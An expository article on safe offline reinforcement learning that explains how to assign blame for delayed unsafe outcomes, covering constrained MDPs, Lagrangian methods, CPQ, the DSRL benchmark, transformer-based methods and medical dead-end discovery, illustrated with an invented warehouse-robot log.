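# Learning safety constraints from delayed unsafe outcomes in reinforcement learning

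## The problem: a bad ending and many earlier actions

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by collecting reward, a number that its designers assign to what they want done. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to prevent collisions, overdoses and other harm, or at least keep them rare. Harm often appears some time after the decision that led to it. A patient may deteriorate days after a harmful dose, and a vehicle may leave the road seconds after entering a bend too fast. When engineers have only a log of past runs, with little more than a record of which ones ended badly, the agent has to work out which earlier decisions led to the bad endings before it can learn to avoid those decisions.

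This is a case of credit assignment, which means deciding how much each step contributed to a later outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and finds that researchers still agree on it only informally. They all want to know how much an action influenced an outcome, but the survey lists about ten ways of measuring that. In safety work the outcome is an accident, and the answer must also be turned into a constraint, a rule that limits what the agent may do next time.

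### States, actions and recorded runs

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state (for a robot, its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory, or run, is one sequence of states and actions from start to end. Many formulas also contain a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward or harm once for every step it lies in the future. For short runs, one can leave it out.

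In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries something, observes the result and tries again. In offline learning, it trains only on a fixed set of recorded runs and can't run new trials. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions in those runs, such as a physician, an older controller or a random number generator. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give medicine as an example in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but the treatment histories of real patients could supply the data.

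Learning from logged data leads to distribution shift, the gap between the situations in the data and those the new policy brings about. A useful new policy must do things the behaviour policy did rarely or never, so the data contain little evidence about what would happen. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with a result about imitation. Suppose an agent is trained on the correct action at every recorded state and still errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on states of the same kind. Over a run of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can carry it into unfamiliar states where it makes more. If the agent can also visit new states under its own policy and learn the correct actions there, the bound grows only with $H\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two terms are 10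 and 0.1. An agent that learns about harm from a log is worse off than this imitator because it isn't given the correct actions.

### A robot with two routes

In an invented example, a log records 100 runs of a robot crossing a warehouse. At step 1, the robot chooses between a shortcut and a longer route. If it takes the shortcut, it either brakes at step 2 or does not. Any collision happens at step 4, two steps after the braking choice.

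| Route (step 1) | Braking (step 2) | Runs | Collisions (step 4) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Brakes | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Shortcut | Does not brake | 40 | 19 | 47.5% |
| Long way | No such choice | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| All runs | | 100 | 22 | 22% |

Overall, the shortcut ended in a collision in 20 of 50 runs (40%), ten times the rate of the long way. But that 40% reflects both the shortcut and a behaviour policy that braked only one time in five.

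### Reward within a budget

To turn "few collisions" into something an agent can be held to, most of the field uses the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Besides its reward, every step carries a cost, a number for how unsafe it was, and the designers set a budget, the total cost they will allow. In the version for runs of limited length that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adopt, the problem is

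$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le \kappa .$$

Here $R$ and $C$ are the sums of the rewards and costs in one run, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average (with the subscript $\pi$, over the runs that policy $\pi$ produces), and $\kappa$ is the budget. A policy that stays within the budget is feasible. Because the limit applies to an average, a feasible policy can still produce a disastrous run if enough harmless ones offset it. To prevent this, *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the budget to zero, which rules out any violation because costs cannot be negative. Offline methods often add another limit. For example, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) caps the new policy's departure from the behaviour policy at a fixed amount to limit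 the distribution shift.

Give the robot a reward of 1 for the shortcut and 0 for the long way, a cost of 1 for a collision, and a budget of 0.05. Its expected cost is then simply its chance of colliding. (A budget of zero would leave it with no feasible policy, since even the long way has a 4% collision rate.) Suppose it always brakes on the shortcut and takes the shortcut with probability $p$. The constraint reads

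$$0.10\,p + 0.04\,(1-p) \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \le \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

If the robot never brakes, 0.475 replaces 0.10, and $p$ can be at most $0.01/0.435$, or about 2%. The first action and the state in which the robot takes it are the same in both cases, but the permitted frequency differs by a factor of seven because of what the robot does one step later. Pignatelli and colleagues make the same point with the example of a key, which is useless to pick up if the agent's policy never leads it to open the door. A constraint that banned the shortcut outright because of that 40% would give up reward that a braking robot could have earned safely.

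The solution also has the robot choose its route at random. If it may not randomise, it has to take the long route every time and earns no reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, gives an example with two states and one constraint in which the best randomised policy earns twice as much reward as the only deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint. A single constraint can therefore make randomising worthwhile, although textbooks tend to mention it in connection with several. The post concedes that random choices are hard to defend in applications such as self-driving cars, where people will want to know who is accountable.

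These calculations treat the log's frequencies as true rates, but the log is very weak evidence for the braked shortcut. One collision in 10 runs is compatible with a true rate from roughly 0.3% to 45% (the exact 95% interval). If the true rate were below 5%, the robot could take the braked shortcut every time. At 45%, it could take it only about 2% of the time, no more often than without braking. The difference between braking and not braking is probably not just luck. If the 20 shortcut collisions had been spread at random over the 50 shortcut runs, the ten braked runs would have had at most one collision only about 3% of the time. But ten runs are too few to determine how large the difference is.

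### A price on cost

The standard way to solve a CMDP is to fold the constraint into the reward. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a number that is never negative, acts as a price on cost:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] - \kappa\big).$$

For a fixed price this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the usual rule,

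$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] - \kappa\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and implementations stop $\lambda$ from falling below zero. The price goes up while the policy overspends and comes down while it has budget to spare.

For the braking robot, the shortcut is worth $1 - 0.10\lambda$ and the long way is worth $-0.04\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The two are equal when $\lambda$ is about 16.7. The robot does best by always taking the shortcut when $\lambda$ is lower and never taking it when $\lambda$ is higher. At the point of equality, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so taking the shortcut one time in six is no better than taking it at any other rate. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls the belief that finding the right $\lambda$ is enough the "scalarization fallacy".

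The tie also causes trouble in training. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated figure to walk while keeping its height under a limit, and it swung between walking normally and lying on the ground as training went on. The robot example shows why. While the robot takes the shortcut, it exceeds the safety limit by 0.05 per run and the penalty rises. Once it switches to the long way, it stays under the limit by 0.01 per run, so the penalty falls five times more slowly. Over a long training it therefore spends about one sixth of the time in its shortcut phase. That is the correct average, but the robot never has a single policy that takes the shortcut one time in six. The usual guarantees cover only the average, and Moskovitz and colleagues had to change how both the policy and the penalty update to prove that the final policy converges.

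An offline agent also cannot measure how unsafe its new policy is and has to estimate this from the log. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a biased estimate moves the safety penalty in the wrong direction, producing a policy that is either unsafe or too cautious.

### What the log records about safety

So far, the robot's log has contained all the information we could want. Real logs vary considerably in what they record about harm, and which methods are usable depends on what is recorded. In one bad run, the robot takes the shortcut, does not brake, and collides at step 4.

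With a cost per step, the log shows 0, 0, 0, 1. Most published methods assume this form. Liu and colleagues use it in their benchmark, which contains more than 75,000 runs from 38 simulated tasks, with a cost recorded at every step. These costs can repeat and vary in size, so a run with three near misses looks different from a run with one. However, they do not identify which actions caused the bad outcome. The 1 appears at step 4, but the robot made its decisions at steps 1 and 2.

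Stop-feedback is a label that marks the first unsafe step, where a monitor or a person halted the run. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, argue that this is what oversight produces in practice, because supervisors end a run and do not score its individual moves. The log then breaks off at the mark. Human supervisors complicate the picture, since they may step in before anything has gone wrong. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the chance of a stop in state $s$ as

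$$P(\text{stop} \mid s,\pi) = 1 - \exp\!\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big),$$

where the sum is the cost the supervisor expects from here on, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ (here properties of the supervisor) express caution. Larger values bring the stop forward. They asked 100 volunteers to watch videos of a simulated agent and say when they would interrupt it. In three of the four episodes they plot, the model came close to the typical human stopping time for at least one setting of $\gamma$. A stop from a cautious person is therefore partly a forecast. In the robot's bad run it might fall on step 3, or already on step 2.

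A run label is a single judgment, safe or unsafe, of a whole run or its first part. The robot's run is labeled only "unsafe". *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) describes how far such labels can narrow down when a violation happened. If the first 20 steps of a run are labeled safe and the first 40 are labeled unsafe, the violation happened somewhere in steps 21 to 40. This assumes that nothing the agent does later can undo a violation.

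The least informative log holds only safe demonstrations and no labels, so the agent can learn about danger only from what the demonstrators didn't do. Removing the collisions from the robot's log leaves 78 runs: 48 by the long way, 9 on the shortcut with braking and 21 on the shortcut without. An agent that merely copied the shortcut runs would learn not to brake, because most of them don't include braking. Expert demonstrations are more useful than these leftover runs, because an expert who passes up a rewarding route presumably has a reason. Other logs include a small amount of unsafe data. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* (2026) starts from a log with no unsafe samples, adds at most 100 unsafe transitions, and relies on a separate description of the constraint.

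### Three meanings of blame

Even with a complete log, the question "which action was to blame?" is ambiguous. It can mean after which step the predicted risk rose, how low the agent could still keep the risk after the action, or whether another action would have changed the outcome. For the robot, the log gives the predicted risk and the lowest risk the robot could still achieve.

| Point in the run | Predicted risk, given the log's habits | Lowest risk still within reach |
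|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 22% | 4% |
| After choosing the shortcut | 40% | 10% |
| After then not braking | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Choosing the shortcut raises the predicted risk by 18 percentage points and failing to brake raises it by only 7.5, so the route contributes more by this measure. The credit assignment literature calls these increments advantages. An advantage is the expected total after an action minus the average over the actions the policy might have taken in that state, so it depends on how the policy usually acted. Failing to brake adds little because the behaviour policy seldom braked, and the earlier prediction already included that risk.

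The right-hand column gives the opposite result. Choosing the shortcut raises the lowest attainable risk by 6 points, and not braking raises it by 37.5. The lowest attainable risk depends on what a competent agent could still have done, not on the habits of earlier drivers. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) takes a related approach, estimating which actions remain feasible independently of any particular policy. For setting a constraint, the lowest attainable risk is usually the more sensible measure, since the new policy need not repeat old mistakes. However, estimating it relies on the rarest data, and the 10% figure comes from those same ten runs.

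Frequencies alone cannot show whether another action would have changed the outcome, because that is a question about cause. If the robot braked only when the floor was dry, for example, the dry floor may have prevented the collisions. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that ordinary action values are comparatively easy to learn because they measure correlation, while causal influence is hard to extract from recorded associations but holds up better when circumstances change. Some of the measures they survey partly address this problem by separating an action's own contribution from luck, meaning everything the agent did not control at that moment. Gelo and colleagues state that their own method finds statistical associations, so it identifies risky situations without showing which actions caused the harm.

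### Two ways to move blame back

Methods attribute the collision at step 4 to the choices at steps 1 and 2 in one of two ways. One is to change the per-step costs before training the policy, so that earlier steps are assigned part of the final cost of 1. Each new cost is called a surrogate cost, a learned per-step cost used in place of one that nobody recorded.

The other leaves the costs where they are and trains a cost critic, a learned estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ of the cost still to come after action $a$ in state $s$. The critic learns from a relation between neighbouring steps,

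$$Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy takes there. Repeated over the log, this passes the cost backwards one step at a time. The collision at step 4 first raises the estimate for the states at step 3, then brings the estimate for not braking to 0.475, and finally reaches the shortcut. What arrives there depends on $a'$: 0.475 if the policy in training does not brake, 0.10 if it does.

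A critic can be combined with rewritten costs, and whether it needs them is a practical question. Gelo and colleagues prove that moving cost between steps does not change which policies are feasible or which one is best, provided each run keeps its total cost. They argue that a critic trained with a non-zero cost only at the moment of failure has trouble learning accurate values for much earlier states, and that spreading the cost along the run makes those values easier to learn from the same amount of data.

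## When every recorded step carries a cost: Constraints Penalized Q-learning

When a cost is recorded at every step, the agent only has to trace each cost back to earlier decisions. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) introduced an early method for this setting, CPQ, in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It handles continuous actions, such as motor torques, and learns from logs containing both safe and unsafe behaviour. Later papers often use it as a baseline.

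### How a late cost reaches an early action

CPQ relies on a cost critic. With a discount, the cost still to come under policy $\pi$ is

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\big].$$

Every term after the first contains a factor $\gamma$. With that factor taken out, the rest is the same kind of sum, starting one step later from the next state $s'$ and the policy's next action $a'$. This gives the discounted form of the relation between neighbouring steps, known as the Bellman equation:

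$$Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

The right-hand side depends only on one recorded step and the critic's current estimate for the next step. Training computes it for many recorded steps and moves the critic's estimate for each step towards the result, an operation called a backup.

If each sweep through the log moves values back by one step, the cost of the warehouse robot's collision reaches the choice of route on the fourth sweep. A cost that occurs 500 steps after the decision would take about 500 sweeps to reach it.

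### What delay does to the estimate

Discounting keeps the sum finite when runs have no fixed end, but it also gives less weight to later harm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation 100 steps away counts for 37% of its cost. One 500 steps away counts for only 0.66% ($0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$), so an accident with a cost of 1 adds less than 0.01 to the cost estimate for the action that led to it. A neural network's ordinary errors can easily hide a difference that small.

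Discounting can make the timing of harm matter more than its amount. Suppose two runs of 1,000 steps each have a total cost of 20, and the discount factor is 0.99. The first run incurs 0.02 at every step, for a discounted total of about 2. The second incurs 1 at each of its last 20 steps, for a discounted total of about 0.001, so from the first step it looks about 2,000 times safer.

A discount closer to 1 lets late costs have more effect on early estimates, but errors also build up because each backup carries over the error in the next state's estimate and adds its own. If every backup adds an error $e$ in the same direction, the total approaches $e/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100e$ at 0.99 and $1000e$ at 0.999. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far CPQ's reward estimate can be from that of the best safe policy. Its leading factor is $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 3,600 at 0.9 and almost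 4 million at 0.99. This worst-case bound is a poor guide to typical errors, but it shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as the horizon grows.

One remedy, used in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is to add up several recorded costs before relying on an estimate, so that a single update carries a cost back several steps. However, the behaviour policy chose the actions in between, so the total may not be right for the new policy. In the robot example, backing up directly from step 4 to the choice of route gives the shortcut a cost of 0.40, even if the new policy always brakes and the correct cost is 0.10.

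### Why adding a Lagrangian is not enough

The obvious design trains a reward critic $Q_r$ and a cost critic on the log, then looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward under two constraints:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big] \le l \quad\text{and}\quad D(\pi,\pi_\beta)\le \xi .$$

Here $l$ is the cost budget, $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, $D$ measures how far the new policy departs from it, and $\xi$ is the most it may depart. Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier.

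Xu and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to meet both constraints. If the log contains unsafe actions, a policy that stays close to the logged behaviour will repeat some of them. The robot's behaviour policy collides in 22% of runs, so no policy very close to it can meet a 5% budget. Deleting the unsafe runs removes the conflict, but also removes rewarding stretches that a better policy could have combined with safe behaviour from other runs. When Xu and colleagues tried the two-multiplier design, the multipliers rose alternately until the reward had little influence.

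The estimate of the new policy's cost, which is used to adjust the multiplier, is another weak point. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that errors in this estimate can compound from one round to the next. Their method, O3SRL, avoids the separate estimate and instead uses a bandit algorithm to choose among a few fixed multipliers, shifting probability between them during training.

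They also tested five fixed multipliers, from 0 to 5, on a simulated drone that had to fly in a circle. Their costs were 18.2, 16.5, 2.5, 0 and 0 times the budget, so raising the multiplier by two settings could take the policy from far over budget to no cost at all. O3SRL's cost was 0.23 times the budget, and its reward of 0.49 was barely above the 0.47 of the best fixed multiplier that stayed within budget. Its main advantage is that nobody has to find that multiplier by testing policies in the real environment.

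### How CPQ works

CPQ drops the requirement to stay close to the behaviour policy and treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. To recognise them, it first trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the log. This neural network compresses each action into a short code and reconstructs it. Codes for familiar actions should stay close to a standard bell curve, so CPQ flags an action if its code departs too far from that curve. The cost critic then minimises

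$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a) - c - \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')\big)^2\Big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where $\nu$ generates the flagged actions. The first term fits the Bellman equation, and the second pushes up the estimated cost of flagged actions. The weight $\alpha$ keeps growing until those estimates reach 1.5 times the budget.

The reward critic then backs up value only through actions that the cost critic judges safe:

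$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\big(Q_c(s',a')\le l\big)\,Q_r(s',a')\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since the method assumes that rewards are never negative, a blocked action gets the lowest possible value. The policy maximises $Q_r$ multiplied by the same indicator. Xu and colleagues first tried the inflated cost critic in an ordinary Lagrangian, but this worked poorly. The inflation tended to also raise the cost estimates of familiar actions near the edge of the data.

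Suppose the robot gets its reward on arrival, 1 by the shortcut and 0.1 by the long way, and the cost budget is 0.15. While the policy doesn't brake, the shortcut has an estimated cost of 0.475, so CPQ blocks it. But braking at step 2 has an estimated cost of only 0.10, which is within the budget, so the policy learns to brake. Later backups lower the shortcut's estimated cost to 0.10, and CPQ stops blocking it. An action missing from the log, such as crossing in reverse, would get an estimated cost of about 0.225 and stay blocked.

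With a budget of 0.05, CPQ blocks the whole shortcut, and the robot earns 0.1 by always going the long way. A robot that took the shortcut one time in six, braking when it did, would meet the same average budget and earn 0.25. CPQ is stricter because it tests each action separately. If the robot ended up on the shortcut anyway, braking and not braking would both score zero, so the policy would have no basis for choosing a 10% risk over a 47.5% risk. A later section covers methods that address this situation by using separate values for unavoidable violations.

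Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated walking robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Each log held 2 million steps, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe one with high reward. The cost was the torque applied to the joints, with a limit of 30 on the discounted total. CPQ stayed within the limit on all three and earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods. It sometimes stayed further below the limit than necessary because the detector had mistakenly flagged familiar actions. These experiments are weak evidence of how CPQ handles delayed costs, since each cost is recorded at the same step as the torque that caused it.

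### The DSRL benchmark

Liu and colleagues built Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), the benchmark that most later papers use. Of its 38 tasks, 21 come from the robot simulator Safety Gymnasium, eight from Bullet Safety Gym and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. To collect the data, they trained several online safe-learning algorithms under different cost limits, pooled the runs, and thinned out those with nearly the same reward and cost. The logs therefore cover cautious and reckless behaviour more evenly than an ordinary operating record would.

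Costs arise when a robot enters a hazardous area, exceeds a speed limit or leaves its permitted region, and when a car crashes or drives off the road. (A later section covers logs that lack such costs and hold only stop-feedback.)

The scores are

$$\text{reward} = \frac{R_\pi - R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{C_\pi}{\kappa},$$

where $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average totals per run, $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest recorded returns for the task, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. A policy counts as safe if its cost score is at most 1. The standard limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators, and papers average the scores over all three. This can hide a failure at the strictest limit. A policy with a cost of 25 per run scores 1.25, 0.63 and 0.31 at limits of 20, 40 and 80, so it passes with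 an average of 0.73.

CPQ did badly on the benchmark. Its average cost was 2.79 times the limit in Safety Gymnasium and reached 12.51 on CarButton2, where a simulated car must press the right buttons while avoiding hazards. In MetaDrive its average cost was only 0.06, but its reward was −0.06, below the worst recorded return. Imitating the safe runs gave a higher average reward than CPQ in all three simulators and kept the average cost within the limit.

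Liu and colleagues attribute both the unsafe behavior and the excessive caution to biased cost estimates. They also found that many methods stayed safe on Bullet's Circle tasks but not on Safety Gymnasium's almost identical ones, which use more, shorter steps. CPQ's cost was 0.33 on Bullet's CarCircle, but 2.29 and 2.69 on the two Safety Gymnasium versions. Longer chains of backups could explain the difference, although the simulators differ in other ways too.

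### Average budgets and zero violations

The benchmark measures average cost, so harmless runs can offset a few disastrous ones. Xu and colleagues call a limit on average cost a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard constraint, which forbids a violation at any step.

The same problem arises between training runs. On DroneRun, Chemingui and colleagues report a mean cost of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18 over three trained policies. Since costs can't be negative, one policy must have had a cost of about twice the budget and the other two almost zero. The average is within the budget, but a user who had trained only one policy might have ended up with the unsafe one.

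Some methods aim for zero violations. FISOR, a 2024 method, looks for states from which the agent can stay safe at every later step. In tests by Chemingui and colleagues, its costs were still 15 and 18 times the limit on Safety Gymnasium's PointCircle tasks. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* presents FOCAL, which also trains on step-by-step safety, but the paper reports average costs so that others can compare results. The usual test of 20 runs for each of three policies could not establish zero violations, because even 60 runs without a violation are compatible with violations in about 5% of runs.

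### Sequence models

Sequence models can avoid backups. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action from recent steps and targets for the reward and cost still to come. During training, these targets are the actual totals from the log. In the robot's bad run, the cost still to come is 1 at every step up to the collision, with no discounting for delay and no chain of estimates. At deployment, the user sets a high reward target and a low cost target, and can change the cost target without retraining.

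However, the model learns which actions preceded good outcomes, including outcomes that were good by luck. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that an ideally trained CDT follows

$$\pi(a\mid s,F) = \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(F\mid s,a)}{P(F\mid s)},$$

where $F$ is the requested pair of totals and $P$ gives its probability under the behaviour policy. Suppose the user asks the robot for the shortcut's reward and no collision. The log has 30 such runs, but the robot braked in only nine of them. The model therefore brakes 30% of the time, up from 20% in the log, and still collides in about 36% of runs.

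Bai and colleagues also bound the gap between the requested totals and the actual ones by a constant times $\varepsilon(1/\alpha_F + 2)H^2$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how often a step has an unpredictable result, $\alpha_F$ is the minimum probability of the requested totals under the behaviour policy, and $H$ is the length of the run. Conditioning on totals is therefore least reliable for long, unpredictable runs and for results that the log rarely contains, which often include safe runs with high reward.

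Recent sequence models use critics again to correct this. RCDT, the method of Bai and colleagues, gives more weight to runs with high reward and low cost, and trains the transformer with a reward critic and an adjustable cost penalty. QPT, the method in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also uses critics when the policy runs. It generates several candidate actions, discards those whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget, and picks the one with the highest estimated reward. An accurate cost critic could distinguish the robot's braked shortcut from the unbraked one, while asking for a collision-free run hardly separates them.

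### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table gives average reward and cost for each simulator. The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues, and the other three from the papers that introduced the methods.

| Method | Tasks | Cost limits | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 38 | Standard | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| Imitation of safe runs | 38 | Standard | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
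| CDT | 38 | Standard | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| RCDT | 34 | Standard | 0.59 / 0.95 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.71 |
| QPT | 38 | 10 | 0.42 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| FOCAL | 26 | 10 (Safety Gymnasium), 5 (others) | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

The newer methods are clearly safer than CPQ, but the rows can't be used to rank methods precisely because the tasks and limits differ. CPQ's average cost on the Bullet tasks is 1.12 in the benchmark paper, 0.29 in the QPT paper and 5.28 in the FOCAL paper.

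RCDT exceeded its cost limit on five tasks: CarCircle2 (2.46), CarCircle1 (2.14), PointGoal2 (1.78), CarGoal2 (1.62) and AntCircle (1.19). Its results omit the four Button tasks. O3SRL met a limit of 5 on all eight Bullet tasks and a limit of 10 on six of seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, all but PointCircle1 (1.31). *DexDICE* (2026), an imitation method that trains without recorded rewards or costs, met the constraint on 31 of 38 tasks in a modified version of the benchmark. FOCAL met its limits on all 26 tasks it was tested on, but these did not include Safety Gymnasium's Circle tasks.

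Only QPT stayed within budget on all 38 tasks, but for each task its developers picked the configuration with the best reward among those that had tested as safe. *Beyond Hard Constraints* objects to the similar practice of reporting the best policy found during training, because it requires a simulator that an offline learner is not supposed to have. Selecting on test results also favours policies that tested well by chance, and several of QPT's cost scores are between 0.98 and 0.99.

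The Button tasks remain largely unsolved, even where the cost is within budget. QPT's rewards on the four tasks range from −0.33 to 0.13, and FOCAL's are about zero on the two where it was tested. On CarButton2, QPT got a reward of −0.33 and used 99% of its cost budget. In the same comparison, imitating the safe runs gave a reward of −0.01 and used 71%.

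## Hospital records: finding treatments that make death harder to avoid

CPQ and its successors need a cost at every step, which hospital records rarely contain. The records list hours of measurements and doses, followed by the patient's discharge or death. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for such records called Dead-end Discovery (DeD). DeD looks only for treatments to avoid, because finding the best treatment would take experiments that no hospital could allow.

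### Dead-ends and rescue states

A dead-end is a state from which the bad outcome is certain, whatever anyone does next. A patient can pass through many dead-ends before dying, so the decisive mistake may appear in the record long before the death. In a rescue state, recovery is certain if the right treatments follow, but a wrong treatment can take the patient out of that state. Most states are neither dead-ends nor rescue states.

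Fatemi and colleagues illustrate the idea with LifeGate, a small grid world in which an agent must reach one exit and avoid another. In one zone, whatever action the agent chooses, it has a 70% chance of moving towards the fatal exit at each step and otherwise stays put. It may spend many steps there before reaching that exit.

Whether a state counts as a dead-end also depends on how much the record includes. In the warehouse log, 19 of the 40 robots that took the shortcut without braking collided, so "on the shortcut, not braking" is not a dead-end. If the log had included speed and stopping distance, it might have shown that those 19 robots were already certain to crash and the other 21 were not.

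### The lowest achievable risk

DeD uses two auxiliary decision problems with the same states, treatments and transitions as the original. In the death problem, the reward is −1 when the patient dies, and in the recovery problem, it is +1 when the patient recovers. All other rewards are 0, and neither problem uses discounting.

In the death problem, the total reward in a run is therefore −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is minus the probability of death. The best policy minimizes that probability. Its value, $Q_D^*(s,a)$, is minus the lowest probability of death achievable after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$.

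Discounting would break this equality. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain death 18 steps away would score about −0.83, about the same as an 83% chance of dying immediately. Without discounting, every dead-end scores exactly −1, however long the patient survives in it.

The values obey a Bellman equation,

$$Q_D^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r_D+\max_{a'}Q_D^*(s',a')\Big],$$

where $r_D$ is the death problem's reward. The cost critic of the previous section uses the next action of the policy in training. Here the maximum selects the next action that leaves the least risk, whatever the clinicians in the record usually did.

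For the robot, a collision takes the place of death. Braking at step 2 scores −0.10 and not braking scores −0.475. The shortcut at step 1 gets the higher of these scores, −0.10. Averaging them by how often each action appears in the log would have given −0.40. The robot could still remove the extra 0.30 of risk by braking, so that risk counts against the later decision not to brake, which lowers the best available score from −0.10 to −0.475.

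Taking a maximum over estimates favours actions that look good by luck. If braked runs truly collide 10% of the time, a sample of ten has about a 35% chance of containing no collision. The shortcut would then score 0 and look safer than the long way. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that overestimated values lead to missed dangers.

The recovery problem acts as a check. If every run ends in either death or recovery, the highest achievable chance of recovery is one minus the lowest achievable chance of death, so

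$$Q_R^*(s,a)=1+Q_D^*(s,a).$$

If the values were exact, the recovery problem would add no information. In practice, DeD trains a separate neural network for each problem and raises a flag only when both give a poor score. This filters out some errors, but both networks learn from the same records, so gaps in those records can affect both.

### The security rule

Let $P_D(s,a)$ be the probability that a treatment leads directly to a dead-end, and $F_D(s,a)$ the probability that it leads directly to death. Fatemi and colleagues call a policy secure if it chooses dangerous treatments rarely enough:

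$$P_D(s,a)+F_D(s,a)\ge\lambda \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s,a)\le 1-\lambda .$$

A treatment with an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or death may thus have a probability of at most 20%. Nobody can check this directly, because the record does not mark the dead-ends. But for any given state and treatment, the value from the death problem splits into three parts,

$$-Q_D^*=M_D+P_D+F_D,$$

where $M_D$ is the chance that the patient avoids both immediate dangers and later dies despite the best possible care. Since $M_D$ cannot be negative, a policy is secure whenever it satisfies

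$$\pi(s,a)\le 1+Q_D^*(s,a).$$

Suppose a treatment leads to a dead-end 10% of the time and to immediate death 5% of the time, and that 20% of the remaining patients die even with the best care. Then $M_D=0.85\times0.20=0.17$ and the value is −0.32. The rule allows the treatment at most 68% of the time, while the security condition alone would allow up to 85%.

The rule protects only weakly against moderate risks. For the robot, it caps the probability of taking the shortcut at 90% and of not braking at 52.5%. A robot that used both allowances in full would collide in about 27% of runs, more than the 22% in the log. A budget on total cost would rule this out, but the security rule limits each action separately, on the assumption that the best choices will follow. In a dead-end, however, the rule is too strict to satisfy, because it caps the probability of every treatment at zero and the probabilities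 must add up to one.

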